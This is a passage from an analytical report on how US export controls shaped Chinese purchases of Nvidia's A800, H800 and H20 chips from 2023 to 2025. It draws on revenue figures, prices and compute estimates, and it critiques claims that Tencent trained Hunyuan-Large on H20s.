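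The workaround had drawbacks. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that DualPipe reserves some of each chip's processing units for communication and uses extra memory to keep two copies of the model's weights. Other researchers later found that the second copy was unnecessary. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million covers only the final run, priced at $2 per chip-hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, and therefore most of the cost of developing these methods.

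DeepSeek-V3 is strong evidence that a skilled team could train a leading model on the H800, but weaker evidence about other buyers. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were less than 2% of the 116,000 H800s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. A company with less capable engineers, or with a model that required more communication between chips, could have lost much more performance.

### What Chinese companies ordered and paid

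In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Inquirer's summary, *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023), $1 billion of this was for about 100,000 A800s to be delivered that year and $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that ByteDance already had 10,000 Nvidia chips and had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million. Both A800 orders work out at about $10,000 per chip, roughly the price of an A100.

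Smaller buyers paid more. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA's Downgraded A800 GPU For China Hits Retail For 100,000 RMB* that the A800 retailed for 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, in 2023, and attributed the price increase to high demand. Banned A100s cost even more. Two vendors in Shenzhen quoted Ye and colleagues $20,000 per chip in June 2023, double the usual price, and a Hong Kong startup received quotes of about $19,150 with no warranty or support.

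The difference between $15,000 and $20,000 may not reflect the value of the A100's faster links. The typical buyers of banned A100s were startups, researchers and app developers who wanted a handful of cards, and slower links matter little at that scale. They may have paid the higher price because they couldn't find A800s in small quantities. Large companies, which had the most to lose from slow links, were buying A800s and H800s directly.

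Nvidia's statements about its revenue cover far more of the market than these prices do. Kress said on Nvidia's August 2023 earnings call that China was within its historical range of 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue, which was $10.32 billion that quarter. Chinese spending was therefore between $2.1 billion and $2.6 billion that quarter, including networking equipment. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown by 171% in a year, so Chinese purchases must have grown very quickly to stay in that range.

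### Was the substitution nearly complete?

China's steady share of Nvidia's revenue is the best evidence that Chinese buyers moved almost all their spending to the permitted chips. The share is a better guide than total sales because the AI boom raised demand everywhere and could have hidden a large loss in China. Using the share removes the growth in demand that China had in common with other markets.

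China's share of Nvidia's revenue could have stayed within its historical range even if the limit reduced sales there. A fall from 25% to 20%, for example, would have cut the share by a fifth and still left it within that range. Chinese demand might also have grown faster than demand elsewhere if buyers could have had the H100, in which case Nvidia would have lost sales even if the share was unchanged. Because chips were scarce, the share also reflects how Nvidia divided its output among customers. A Chinese model developer told Qian (2023), in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that supplies would stay tight for one to two years.

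Fear of another ban also inflated the figures. Companies stockpiled A800s because they expected Washington to restrict them next, and experts told Qian that new controls generally didn't affect confirmed orders. Buyers therefore had a reason to order chips in 2023 that they would otherwise have ordered later. Nvidia told Qian that internet companies often order many months ahead, so some of the advance ordering was ordinary practice. None of the published figures separate stockpiling from normal orders or from orders driven by the boom.

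Even without these complications, high spending would not show that the cut did no harm. One Baidu employee told the *Financial Times* that the company couldn't train any large language model without Nvidia's chips. A buyer that dependent on Nvidia will pay the same price for a worse chip, which keeps spending retention high while compute retention falls. Large buyers paid about as much for an A800 as for an A100, and Epoch AI uses almost the same price range for the H800 as for the H100, so each dollar bought roughly the same peak computing speed. But if a training run took 10% to 30% longer, each dollar bought 77% to 91% as much useful work. The loss would be close to zero for a team that could overlap communication with computation as well as DeepSeek did.

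Chinese companies also had to wait for the H800. Nvidia had begun shipping the H100 by October 2022, but in early May 2023 it was still not shipping the H800 in high volumes, according to Reuters. For more than six months, the best chip a Chinese company could buy in quantity was an A800, with about a third of the H100's computing speed. In October 2023, Li (2023) reported in *US Asks Nvidia to Immediately Stop Export AI Chip to China* that Tencent and ByteDance had ordered large quantities of H800s but still had not received any. This seems inconsistent with the earlier report that Tencent was already using the chip, and it casts some doubt on Epoch's estimate of H800 sales, though Alibaba, Baidu and smaller companies may have received most of the chips.

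Many of the orders for 2024 were unlikely to become sales. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, before the new rule took effect in mid-November. The 2024 orders had by then grown to more than $5 billion. In late October, the US government applied the rule to Nvidia immediately, which cut short the effort to deliver early. In November, Nvidia said that China and the other restricted destinations had accounted for about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, and Fortune (2023) quoted its forecast that sales there would "decline significantly" in the quarter to January 2024.

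## October 2023 to December 2024: the H20's slow start and rise

When the October 2023 rule ended sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia had no replacement ready to ship in volume, and its Chinese business shrank within one quarter. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* reports that data-centre sales to China fell significantly in the quarter to January 2024 because of US licensing requirements. China's share of data-centre revenue dropped to a "mid-single-digit percentage", and Kress expected a similar share the next quarter (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*).

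Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue was $18.4 billion that quarter, so a 5% share would be about $0.9 billion. In the previous quarter, China and the other restricted destinations had brought in about 25% of $14.5 billion, or $3.6 billion. Sales to China therefore fell by roughly 75%, while sales to the rest of the world rose by about 60%, from $10.9 billion to $17.5 billion. Customers elsewhere were waiting for chips, so Nvidia could sell them the output it could no longer send to China.

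The fall is weak evidence of whether Chinese companies wanted a weaker chip, because they could hardly buy one. In November 2023 Patel and colleagues expected the H20 to enter mass production within a month. But supply-chain sources quoted by Potkin (2024), in *Exclusive-Nvidia cuts China prices in Huawei chip fight, sources say*, said it became widely available in China only in April 2024. That was almost six months after sales of the older chips stopped. Some companies also had stockpiled A800s to use in the meantime.

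### A slow chip with expensive memory

The H20 had about 15% of the H100's computing speed, but its memory was 20% larger and 19% faster. Patel and colleagues thought it was more like the H200, which Nvidia was about to launch, than the H100.

The extra memory made the H20 expensive to produce. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Potkin that the chip cost more to make than the H100 but sold for half the price. Nvidia therefore bore part of the cost of the export limit by earning less profit on each chip.

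The H20 also needed CoWoS, the packaging process that joins an AI chip to its memory, unlike the L20 and L2, two smaller chips Nvidia designed for China at the same time. CoWoS capacity was already short, and Patel and colleagues concluded from the H20's arrival that the shortage would last longer than they had forecast. Each H20 took up packaging capacity that Nvidia could have used for an unrestricted chip.

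### The price contest with Huawei

The Chinese technology company Huawei was already selling an AI chip, the Ascend 910B, when the H20 arrived. In May 2024 Potkin's sources said H20s were abundant in the Chinese market, which they took as a sign of weak demand. Some sellers priced the H20 more than 10% below the 910B.

| Distributors' prices, May 2024 | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
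| One card | about 100,000 yuan ($14,000) | above 120,000 yuan ($17,000) |
| Server with eight cards | 1.1–1.3 million yuan | from 1.3–1.5 million yuan |

Prices varied with the size of the order, so large companies may have paid less for either chip.

Government tenders also suggested weak demand for the H20. Reuters found five state or state-affiliated buyers interested in the chip over six months, compared with more than a dozen for the 910B. But the records were incomplete, and state buyers were probably the most likely to follow Beijing's directive to buy Chinese chips. Two of Potkin's three sources said officials had relaxed that directive in recent months. Private demand already looked stronger, since Alibaba had ordered more than 30,000 H20s, which would cost over $400 million at the distributors' price.

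The H20 faced much stronger competition than the A800 and H800 had. Huawei only began to challenge Nvidia in 2023, and the H20 was slow enough for a domestic chip to beat it on some measures. Lim cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese companies had lost interest in Nvidia's downgraded chips as the gap between them and cheaper domestic chips narrowed. Chinese chipmakers also presented their products as the safer choice, because Washington might ban the next Nvidia chip too.

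Nvidia's price cut makes spending a less reliable measure of substitution. If buyers take the same number of chips at a lower price, spending retention falls even though just as many buyers have switched to the permitted chip. The cut also made each unit of computing cheaper, and competition from Huawei gave Nvidia a reason to keep the price low.

Nvidia's advantage was its software. Most Chinese AI companies had built their programs on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing code that runs on its chips, and switching to Huawei's chips would take time and money. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to make $12 billion selling AI GPUs to China* reports Patel's judgement that the H20 outperformed Huawei's chips in practice because it had better memory, despite its weaker specifications.

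### The rise, checked against Nvidia's accounts

By mid-2024 the outlook had changed. According to Tom's Hardware, the *Financial Times* reported analysts' forecasts that Nvidia would ship more than a million H20s to China that year at $12,000 to $13,000 each. Those sales would bring in over $12 billion, more than Nvidia's total revenue from China in the previous fiscal year. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to sell about 550,000 of its 910B chips.

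In December 2024 the analyst Claus Aasholm wrote that H20 sales were growing by 50% a quarter, twice the rate for the H100. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, inferred from his figures that Nvidia was earning tens of billions of dollars from the chip. That can't be right for 2024, because Nvidia's revenue billed to China from all products was $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025.

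The growth rate itself is more credible. Nvidia doesn't publish quarterly H20 sales for 2024, but it does report revenue from customers billed in China:

| Quarter ending | Revenue billed to China | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $4.0 billion | |
| January 2024 | about $1.9 billion | −52% |
| April 2024 | about $2.5 billion | about +30% |
| July 2024 | about $3.7 billion | +46% |
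| October 2024 | $5.4 billion | +48% |
| January 2025 | about $5.5 billion | +2% |

Each of the two January figures is the annual total minus the total for the first nine months, and the July figure is the nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

Aasholm's figure fits the two latest quarters Nvidia had reported when he wrote. Growth almost stopped in the next quarter. Nvidia's totals include gaming cards and other products, so H20 sales could have kept rising if sales of those products fell, but another 50% increase looks unlikely.

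A rough adjustment for other products gives a better estimate of H20 sales. In the quarter to January 2024, when data-centre sales to China were about $0.9 billion, Nvidia billed about $1 billion to China for everything else. If this amount stayed the same each quarter, data-centre revenue from China grew by about 75% in the quarter to July and 65% in the quarter to October, then by about 2%. For the whole of fiscal 2025:

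$17.1 billion − (4 × $1 billion) = about $13 billion

This figure is close to the analysts' $12 billion and Epoch AI's $13.3 billion. It doesn't depend on an assumed H20 price or sales volume, so it gives the $12 billion estimate some independent support. The comparison is imprecise because the $13 billion includes networking equipment and leaves out any H20s that Chinese companies paid for through offices in Singapore.

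The same accounts cast doubt on a more optimistic forecast. In May, Patel told Potkin that Nvidia would ship close to a million H20s to China in the second half of 2024. At $12,000 each, a million chips would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia billed only about $10.9 billion to China for all its products between August 2024 and January 2025. Either Nvidia shipped fewer chips than Patel expected or it billed many of them elsewhere.

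Growth of 50% a quarter was also less impressive than it sounds, because it started from a very low level. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 22% before the new rule to 9% in the quarter after it, then rose to 15% by October 2024 as the H20 brought back much of the lost business. Even so, revenue billed to China in the quarter to October 2024 was 34% higher than a year earlier, while Nvidia's total revenue was 94% higher.

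### Why a slow chip sold

At half the H100's price, the H20 was a poor buy for computing speed and a good one for memory bandwidth:

Price per unit of computing speed = 0.5 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3 times the H100's

Price per unit of memory bandwidth = 0.5 ÷ 1.19 = 0.42 times the H100's

Launch prices from Del Sozzo and colleagues imply a roughly twofold gap between the H20 and H200, which is smaller than the first ratio. Neither set of prices is very reliable, but the two ratios differ so much that the H20's value clearly depended on the work a company bought it for.

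Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, a language model released in November 2024, can serve as an example of both kinds of work. Like DeepSeek-V3, it is a mixture of experts. It has 389 billion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each token, according to Tencent's technical report, *Hunyuan-Large* (2024).

Suppose that a server with eight chips generates text for one user, with the weights stored at 8 bits each. For every token, the chips have to read 52 gigabytes of weights between them:

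Eight H20s: 52 GB ÷ (8 × 4.0 TB/s) = 1.6 milliseconds

Eight H100s: 52 GB ÷ (8 × 3.35 TB/s) = 1.9 milliseconds

The arithmetic for each token takes the H20s only about 0.04 milliseconds, so making them compute faster would save almost no time. According to ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, the H20's delay between tokens is 25% shorter than the H100's when the chips serve few users. The H20's higher bandwidth alone would shorten the delay by 16%, so the 25% figure must include some other advantage.

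The H20 also has more memory than the H100. The eight H20s have 768 gigabytes, which leaves 379 for users' conversations once the model is loaded, compared with 251 on eight H100s. The H20 server can therefore keep about 50% more conversations in memory, although its slow computing would start to limit performance as the number of users grew.

Real systems can be much slower than these limits. Tencent reported in a model's README, the introductory document that accompanies its code, that eight H20s generated 19.8 tokens per second for one request, or one every 50 milliseconds. Reading the weights should account for only a small part of that time, so most of it probably went on software overhead and exchanging data between chips. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the README.

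When handling four requests at once, the same server produced 74.9 tokens per second in total. Each token needs about 104 billion operations, so the chips were doing less than 8 trillion operations per second, or about 0.3% of their combined peak. The H20's low computing speed was not a handicap at that level of use.

Training the same model is a different matter. Tencent's researchers give this formula for the operations needed, where N is the number of weights used for each token and D is the number of training tokens:

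Operations = 9.59 × N × D + 2.3 × 10⁸ × D

The more common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Tencent used a multiplier higher than 6 to account for long texts and the mixture-of-experts design. With 52 billion weights and 7 trillion tokens, Tencent's formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 required.

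If chips run at 40% of their 16-bit peak, about what DeepSeek achieved on the H800, the work comes to:

H20: 3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (40% × 148 trillion per second) = about 16.4 million chip-hours

H100: 3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (40% × 990 trillion per second) = about 2.4 million chip-hours

To finish in 60 days, a company would need about 11,400 H20s, costing about $137 million at $12,000 each, or about 1,700 H100s, costing about $41 million at $24,000 each. The H20's ample memory bandwidth and fast links might let it run closer to its peak than the H100. If it reached 60% of peak while the H100 stayed at 40%, the company would need about 7,600 H20s for $91 million, still more than twice the cost of the H100s. It would also need several times as many servers and the space to house them.

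The H20's low price per unit of memory bandwidth explains why it made sense for Chinese companies to buy many of them to run trained models, even if they would have preferred H100s for training. Neither calculation shows how the companies used the chips, however.

### Hunyuan-Large and "Whack-a-Chip"

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper by three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, and presented this as evidence that limits on hardware were failing. If Tencent did so, the H20 could substitute for stronger chips in training, the work that the 2023 rule had restricted most.

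Their main evidence is the README, which they describe as Tencent explicitly stating that it trained the model on H20s. But in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, under the hardware requirements for training, Tencent wrote only that it had tested the process on the H20. It listed a minimum of 32 chips for full fine-tuning and eight for a lighter method that trains only a small set of added weights.

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a small amount of extra data and requires far less computing than pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens. At the speed calculated above, 32 H20s would need almost 60 years to pre-train Hunyuan-Large, so Tencent's instructions can only be about what users might do with the model after pre-training.

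Gupta and colleagues also examined the published code for signs of the chips that Tencent had used:

- The code relies on a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out Nvidia's rival AMD.
- It uses a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100's generation.
- It lets chips in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products.

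They acknowledged that they could conclude nothing more from the code. An A100, A800, H100 or H800 would pass all three tests, just as an H20 would. Tencent also published its training scripts to help others fine-tune the model, and it may have used different scripts for pre-training.

Tencent's other documents don't show which chips it used to train the model. *Hunyuan-Large* describes the pre-training in detail but doesn't name any chips, and the model card, Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, doesn't name any either. A footnote in the technical report gives some reason to doubt that they were H20s. Tencent had started training a larger, unreleased model in November 2023, about five months before the H20 became widely available. It must have had other chips capable of training a large model, and could have used them for Hunyuan-Large.

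*The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted to stop H20 exports, is more cautious about the claim that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. It notes that the instructions in Tencent's README cover only fine-tuning. But it also cites an independent analysis as confirmation, although that analysis relies on the same README and so can't confirm the claim. If Tencent had several thousand H20s, it could have pre-trained the model on them between April and November 2024, but the public evidence shows only that it fine-tuned and ran the model on them.

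### What hardware limits can achieve

Gupta and colleagues concluded from the case that export controls on chips are "leaky proxies" for control over AI, because better software keeps making weak hardware more useful. They expected Nvidia to answer each new threshold with a chip just below it, and Chinese companies to find ways of training on that chip. Lowering the threshold would not be enough, in their view, because those companies could also stockpile chips, smuggle them or buy domestic ones. They suggested that the US government identify the most harmful uses of AI and regularly test what models trained on restricted hardware could do.

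Their argument depends partly on a large error. They put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, citing a news article whose headline gives a gap of 28%. Matching the computing speed of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, whereas a company could make up for a loss of a quarter by buying a third more chips.

The software methods they describe are real, and Tencent used several of them, including the mixture-of-experts design and shorter number formats. But a company with H100s can use all of them too, so they reduce the cost of training on either chip without removing the H20's disadvantage.

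How much this weakens the case against hardware limits depends on their purpose. Better software undermines limits meant to prevent a rival from ever building a model with a fixed level of ability, because reaching that level takes less and less computing. If the aim is to keep the rival behind, software that both sides can use makes much less difference.

The main reply to *Whack-a-Chip* is that training on weaker chips can succeed and still cost more. IFP argued that Chinese companies would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to American chips. It cited DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never a lack of money. IFP separately estimated that Chinese companies could use the H200 to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones for roughly 50% more. The extra cost would be higher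 with the H20, which is much slower than the H200.

Leicht called the H20 a chip "for deployment, not development" in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* and argued that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive leading model. The figures for Hunyuan-Large suggest that such a country could build a model of that size, since 11,400 H20s were only about 1% of the year's sales.

Larger models would be harder to train on H20s. Meta used 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s to train Llama 3, according to Tom's Hardware. If both chips ran at the same share of their peak speed, doing that work in 90 days would take about 14,000 H100s or 95,000 H20s. The H20s would cost more than $1.1 billion, over three times as much as the H100s, and would be about a tenth of all the H20s Nvidia sold in 2024.

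## January to July 2025: the rush for the H20 and the licence requirement

On 2 April 2025 The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year. It cited two people with direct knowledge. Nvidia declined to comment, according to MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025). Two weeks later Reuters' sources put the total since January at $18 billion, according to The Financial Express' *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark* (2025).

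For comparison, Nvidia billed $17.1 billion to China for all its products in fiscal 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 325,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 at about $12,200 each, or $4.0 billion in total, so the new orders were worth about four times that quarter's H20 sales. Nikkei Asia, citing its own sources, similarly reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, and wanted them by the end of May if possible. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion, or at least about $12,000 per chip.

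The $16 billion is harder to convert into a number of chips, because Nvidia may have charged more for some of them. Many of the orders were for an upgraded H20 with the newer memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to a report by The Information that Chen cites in *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*.

### DeepSeek's models and the fear of a ban

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3 that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Chinese companies hurried to offer it to their users, and Tencent began adding DeepSeek to WeChat in February. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*, attributed the rush for H20s to this demand.

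The H20 was unusually well suited to running R1. Like DeepSeek-V3, R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The model fits in the 768 gigabytes of a server with eight H20s but not in the 640 gigabytes of one with eight H800s, so a company using H800s would need a second server or a more compressed copy. Reasoning models also generate far more text than chatbots that answer immediately, and generating text was the H20's strength. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Huang said they use 1,000 times as many tokens, though Nvidia, which sells the chips, has an interest in a high figure.

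Chinese companies also rushed to buy the H20 because they feared a ban, as they had with the A800 in 2023. Nikkei Asia's sources said the three companies had begun preparing for limits on the H20 in 2024, before R1 existed. An executive at a large Chinese technology company told the publication that every major company in the industry had been stockpiling.

The surge in demand could have come from stockpiling or from heavy use, and its timing fits both. Reuters reported in January that US officials were considering curbs on the H20, the same month that DeepSeek became famous. Reuters' *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand* described a March notice to clients in which H3C, a large Chinese server maker, said its H20 stock was nearly gone. H3C then denied having issued the notice, but a server distributor separately told Reuters that H20s promised to it had gone to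 other buyers at higher prices. Less than a year earlier, sellers had been pricing the H20 below Huawei's chip. The market had clearly tightened since then, but either stockpiling or heavy use could have caused that.

Delivery dates are more informative, because a company that needs chips for its users wants them as the users arrive, while a company expecting a ban wants them all at once. Asking for a year's supply by the end of May therefore looks like fear of a ban. However, Reuters' sources said major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting H20 deliveries by the end of the year, which suggests that some orders followed a more ordinary schedule.

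Data on how soon companies put the chips to work, and on what they charged each other for computing time, would be better evidence. Stockpiling raises the price of chips but has little effect on the rent for those already running, whereas a surge in demand from users raises both. Neither set of figures is public for these months. The closest available evidence is a report by the Chinese business outlet Caijing, summarised by Chen, that ByteDance had stockpiled about 100 billion yuan ($13.7 billion) of chips and that Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan's worth from it in the first quarter. If true, ByteDance had more chips than it immediately needed, while Tencent was short of them. ByteDance called the report untrue. The stockpile also can't have consisted only of H20s, because ByteDance would then have held about three quarters of the roughly $18 billion worth that Nvidia had sold to all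 customers by April.

DeepSeek probably explains why companies wanted more H20s than in 2024, and fear of a ban probably explains why they ordered so many months' worth at once. How much of the $16 billion is due to each is unknown.

### A limit on memory and links

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to China, Hong Kong, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by taking delivery abroad. On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

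The new requirement covered memory and links between chips, which the 2023 thresholds had not limited. Its only numerical limits were the H20's own specifications. The phrase "or combination thereof" left it unclear how officials would judge a chip that matched the H20 on one measure and fell short on the other. But slowing the processor further would no longer help a chip avoid the restrictions. Huang told investors in May that Nvidia could not reduce the Hopper design any further to comply.

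Officials justified the requirement by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, connect this concern to the H20's fast links, which make it easier to combine many weak chips into one powerful system. The requirement still limited each chip individually, but the limits now covered memory and links too. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to the MI308, which Nvidia's rival AMD sold in China, and to equivalent products.

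Chinese companies had long expected a step like this but did not know when it would come. Reuters' sources said Nvidia had not warned at least some major customers in the week before it made the news public, and that even its sales team in China seemed unaware of it.

### From $16 billion of orders to $4.6 billion of sales

Nvidia's accounts show how little of the rush turned into deliveries. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s between 27 January, when its quarter began, and 9 April. It could not ship another $2.5 billion due by the end of the quarter on 27 April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to July. Kress, its finance chief, gave investors no sign that any of this could still go out, since the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. Together the three amounts come close to the reported orders:

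$4.6 billion + $2.5 billion + $8.0 billion = $15.1 billion

Kress said there were also orders for later quarters but didn't give an amount. Huang may have given one in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), where he said Nvidia had "walked away from $15 billion of sales". If he meant all the sales Nvidia lost, $10.5 billion were in the two quarters to July and about $4.5 billion were later. With the $4.6 billion already delivered, orders would total $19.6 billion. That is slightly more than the $18 billion Reuters' sources gave, which would make sense if some of the chips delivered in February filled orders from 2024. But Huang was speaking loosely and might have meant the $15.1 billion total.

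The Information's figure of $16 billion is credible for orders, but less than a third of that became sales. The $8 billion is the least certain of Nvidia's own numbers. On the May call, the analyst Ben Reitzes said it was roughly $3 billion more than most people had expected, and Kress replied that it was "a possibility" for the quarter. Nvidia was also campaigning against the licence requirement, so it had a reason not to understate the cost.

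The $4.5 billion charge Nvidia took in the April quarter doesn't belong in this sum, because adding it to the lost sales would count the same chips twice. The charge covers H20s in stock and materials Nvidia had committed to buy, valued at Nvidia's cost rather than the sale price. Nvidia had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but reduced it by reusing some of the materials.

In the quarter to July Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China. China's share of Nvidia's $41.1 billion data-centre revenue fell to a low single-digit percentage, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A 3% share would be about $1.2 billion, compared with the $8 billion Nvidia had expected from H20 sales alone. *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025) reports that revenue billed to China from all products was $2.8 billion, down from $3.7 billion a year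 earlier. When H20 sales stopped, buyers did not move their spending to Nvidia's other data-centre products.

### The stranded chips as a test

The licence requirement left Nvidia with finished H20s that it could legally sell almost anywhere except China, while AI companies around the world wanted more chips. If the H20 had been attractive in its own right at the price Nvidia charged in China, companies in other countries should have bought this stock.

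Nvidia did not expect buyers outside China to take the H20. Kress said in May that the chip "does not have a market outside of China", although it had been on sale for over a year. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia’s chips are among the world’s hottest commodities*, asked why Nvidia would write the chips off instead of selling them. The analyst Matthew Bryson answered that the H20 went to China "because everyone would choose something better". Supply-chain researchers told Sternlicht they expected Nvidia to throw the stock away.

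Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August reports about $650 million of H20 sales to a single customer outside China in the quarter to July. Nvidia had already written off some of this stock, so it reversed $180 million of the earlier charge. It described the customer as "unrestricted", which rules out the foreign branch of a Chinese company, but did not disclose the price or the number of chips. At Epoch's central 2025 price of $11,400 per chip, the sale comes to about 57,000 chips, and at half that price to about 114,000.

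So Kress's statement in May was only slightly too strong. The $650 million sale was worth 8% of what Nvidia had expected to sell in China that quarter, and it went to a single customer. Nvidia's shipments of the H100 and H200 rose in the same three months, so demand for the Hopper generation was healthy and buyers outside China mostly chose its stronger chips. If the sale included a large discount, it is even weaker evidence of demand at the price charged in China.

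The test has two weaknesses. Nvidia may not have tried very hard to sell the chips, because heavily discounted H20s could, as Bryson pointed out, take sales from its better products. The H20's cheap memory bandwidth might also have appealed to companies anywhere that generated a lot of text for few users per chip. But most large AI services answer many people at once, which removes that advantage. Each chip also needs space, power and a share of a server, so buyers have reason to prefer fewer, faster chips.

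Even allowing for both, most of the H20's Chinese sales were due to the export ceiling, because the chip sold for billions of dollars a quarter in China and had one known customer elsewhere. Most of what Chinese buyers spent on the H20 would therefore have gone to stronger chips without the ceiling, and spending retention is supposed to measure this kind of spending.

### Correcting for advance buying

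Companies that expect a rule buy early, which raises sales before the rule takes effect and lowers them afterwards while they use up their stock. Comparing the quarter before a rule with the quarter after it therefore overstates how much demand the rule destroyed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers normally spend $100 million a quarter on a chip. A new rule will leave them only a weaker chip, on which they would spend $80 million, so true spending retention is 80%. Expecting the rule, they buy an extra $40 million of the old chip before it takes effect and $40 million less of the weaker one in the quarter after.

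| | Quarter before the rule | Quarter after the rule | After ÷ before | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advance buying | $100 million | $80 million | 80% | $90 million |
| Advance buying | $140 million | $40 million | 29% | $90 million |

Early buying moves $40 million across the deadline without changing the total, so the average stays at $90 million. An analyst who knows from earlier quarters that $100 million is normal can then recover the true figure for the quarter after the rule:

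(2 × $90 million) − $100 million = $80 million

This works only if the period is long enough for buyers to use up their stock, and if the earlier quarters include no stockpiling. It also assumes that each dollar spent early replaces a dollar spent later. A dollar spent stockpiling stronger chips might replace more than a dollar of later spending, because a company would need more of the weaker chips to do the same work.

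No weaker Nvidia data-centre chip replaced the H20 in April 2025, so there is no retention rate to calculate across that deadline. The zero H20 sales that followed in China reflect what Nvidia could sell, so including them in an average would understate demand under the 2023 thresholds. The figures for the period before the deadline do need correcting, and the correction depends heavily on whether one uses orders or deliveries.

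Orders were badly inflated. If the $16 billion to $18 billion in orders was meant to cover all of 2025, demand was $4.0 billion to $4.5 billion a quarter, hardly more than at the end of 2024. If buyers would have kept ordering at the pace of Nvidia's planned deliveries for the two quarters to July, demand was about $7.5 billion a quarter. Underlying demand was probably between these two estimates, well below $16 billion a quarter.

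The rush inflated deliveries much less than orders, because the licence requirement came before most of the rush orders had shipped. Nvidia sold about $64 million of H20s a day up to 9 April and had planned to ship about $130 million a day for the rest of the quarter. The $4.6 billion it sold was only about 15% more than Epoch's figures imply for the last quarter of 2024. Sales in that earlier quarter may also include some stockpiling, since companies had begun to prepare by then, but the amount was probably small because revenue billed to China had almost stopped growing by January.

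## July 2025 to December 2026: chips Washington allowed and Beijing held back

In July 2025 the US government reversed its April decision and told Nvidia that it would license H20 sales to China again. It issued the licences in August, on condition that Nvidia pay it 15% of its revenue from the chip. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Also in August, Nvidia told investors that it could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if political problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. Its total sales under the licences were about $60 million, or roughly 5,000 chips at Epoch AI's central price of $11,400.

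A few months earlier, the same Chinese companies had been trying to order a year's supply at once. The main obstacle was now the Chinese government. Neither supply nor American policy can explain why sales were so low, since Nvidia's forecast implies that it had the chips to sell.

### What Beijing told buyers

News reports disagree about how firmly officials intervened in the summer of 2025. Liu's *China Demands Companies to Halt Nvidia Chip Orders Over Security Concerns* cites three people who said China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others to suspend purchases of Nvidia chips over data security concerns. Longport's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying*, which draws on Reuters, reports that regulators questioned companies about their H20 orders but did not ban the purchases. Nvidia's near-zero sales fit Liu's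 account better, although a company that depends on its regulator's goodwill might also drop an order after being asked to justify it.

Weak demand is a poorer explanation. Executives told Reuters that Nvidia's chips still far outperformed Chinese ones, which were in short supply. Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia to keep 55% of the Chinese market in 2025, down from 66% the year before.

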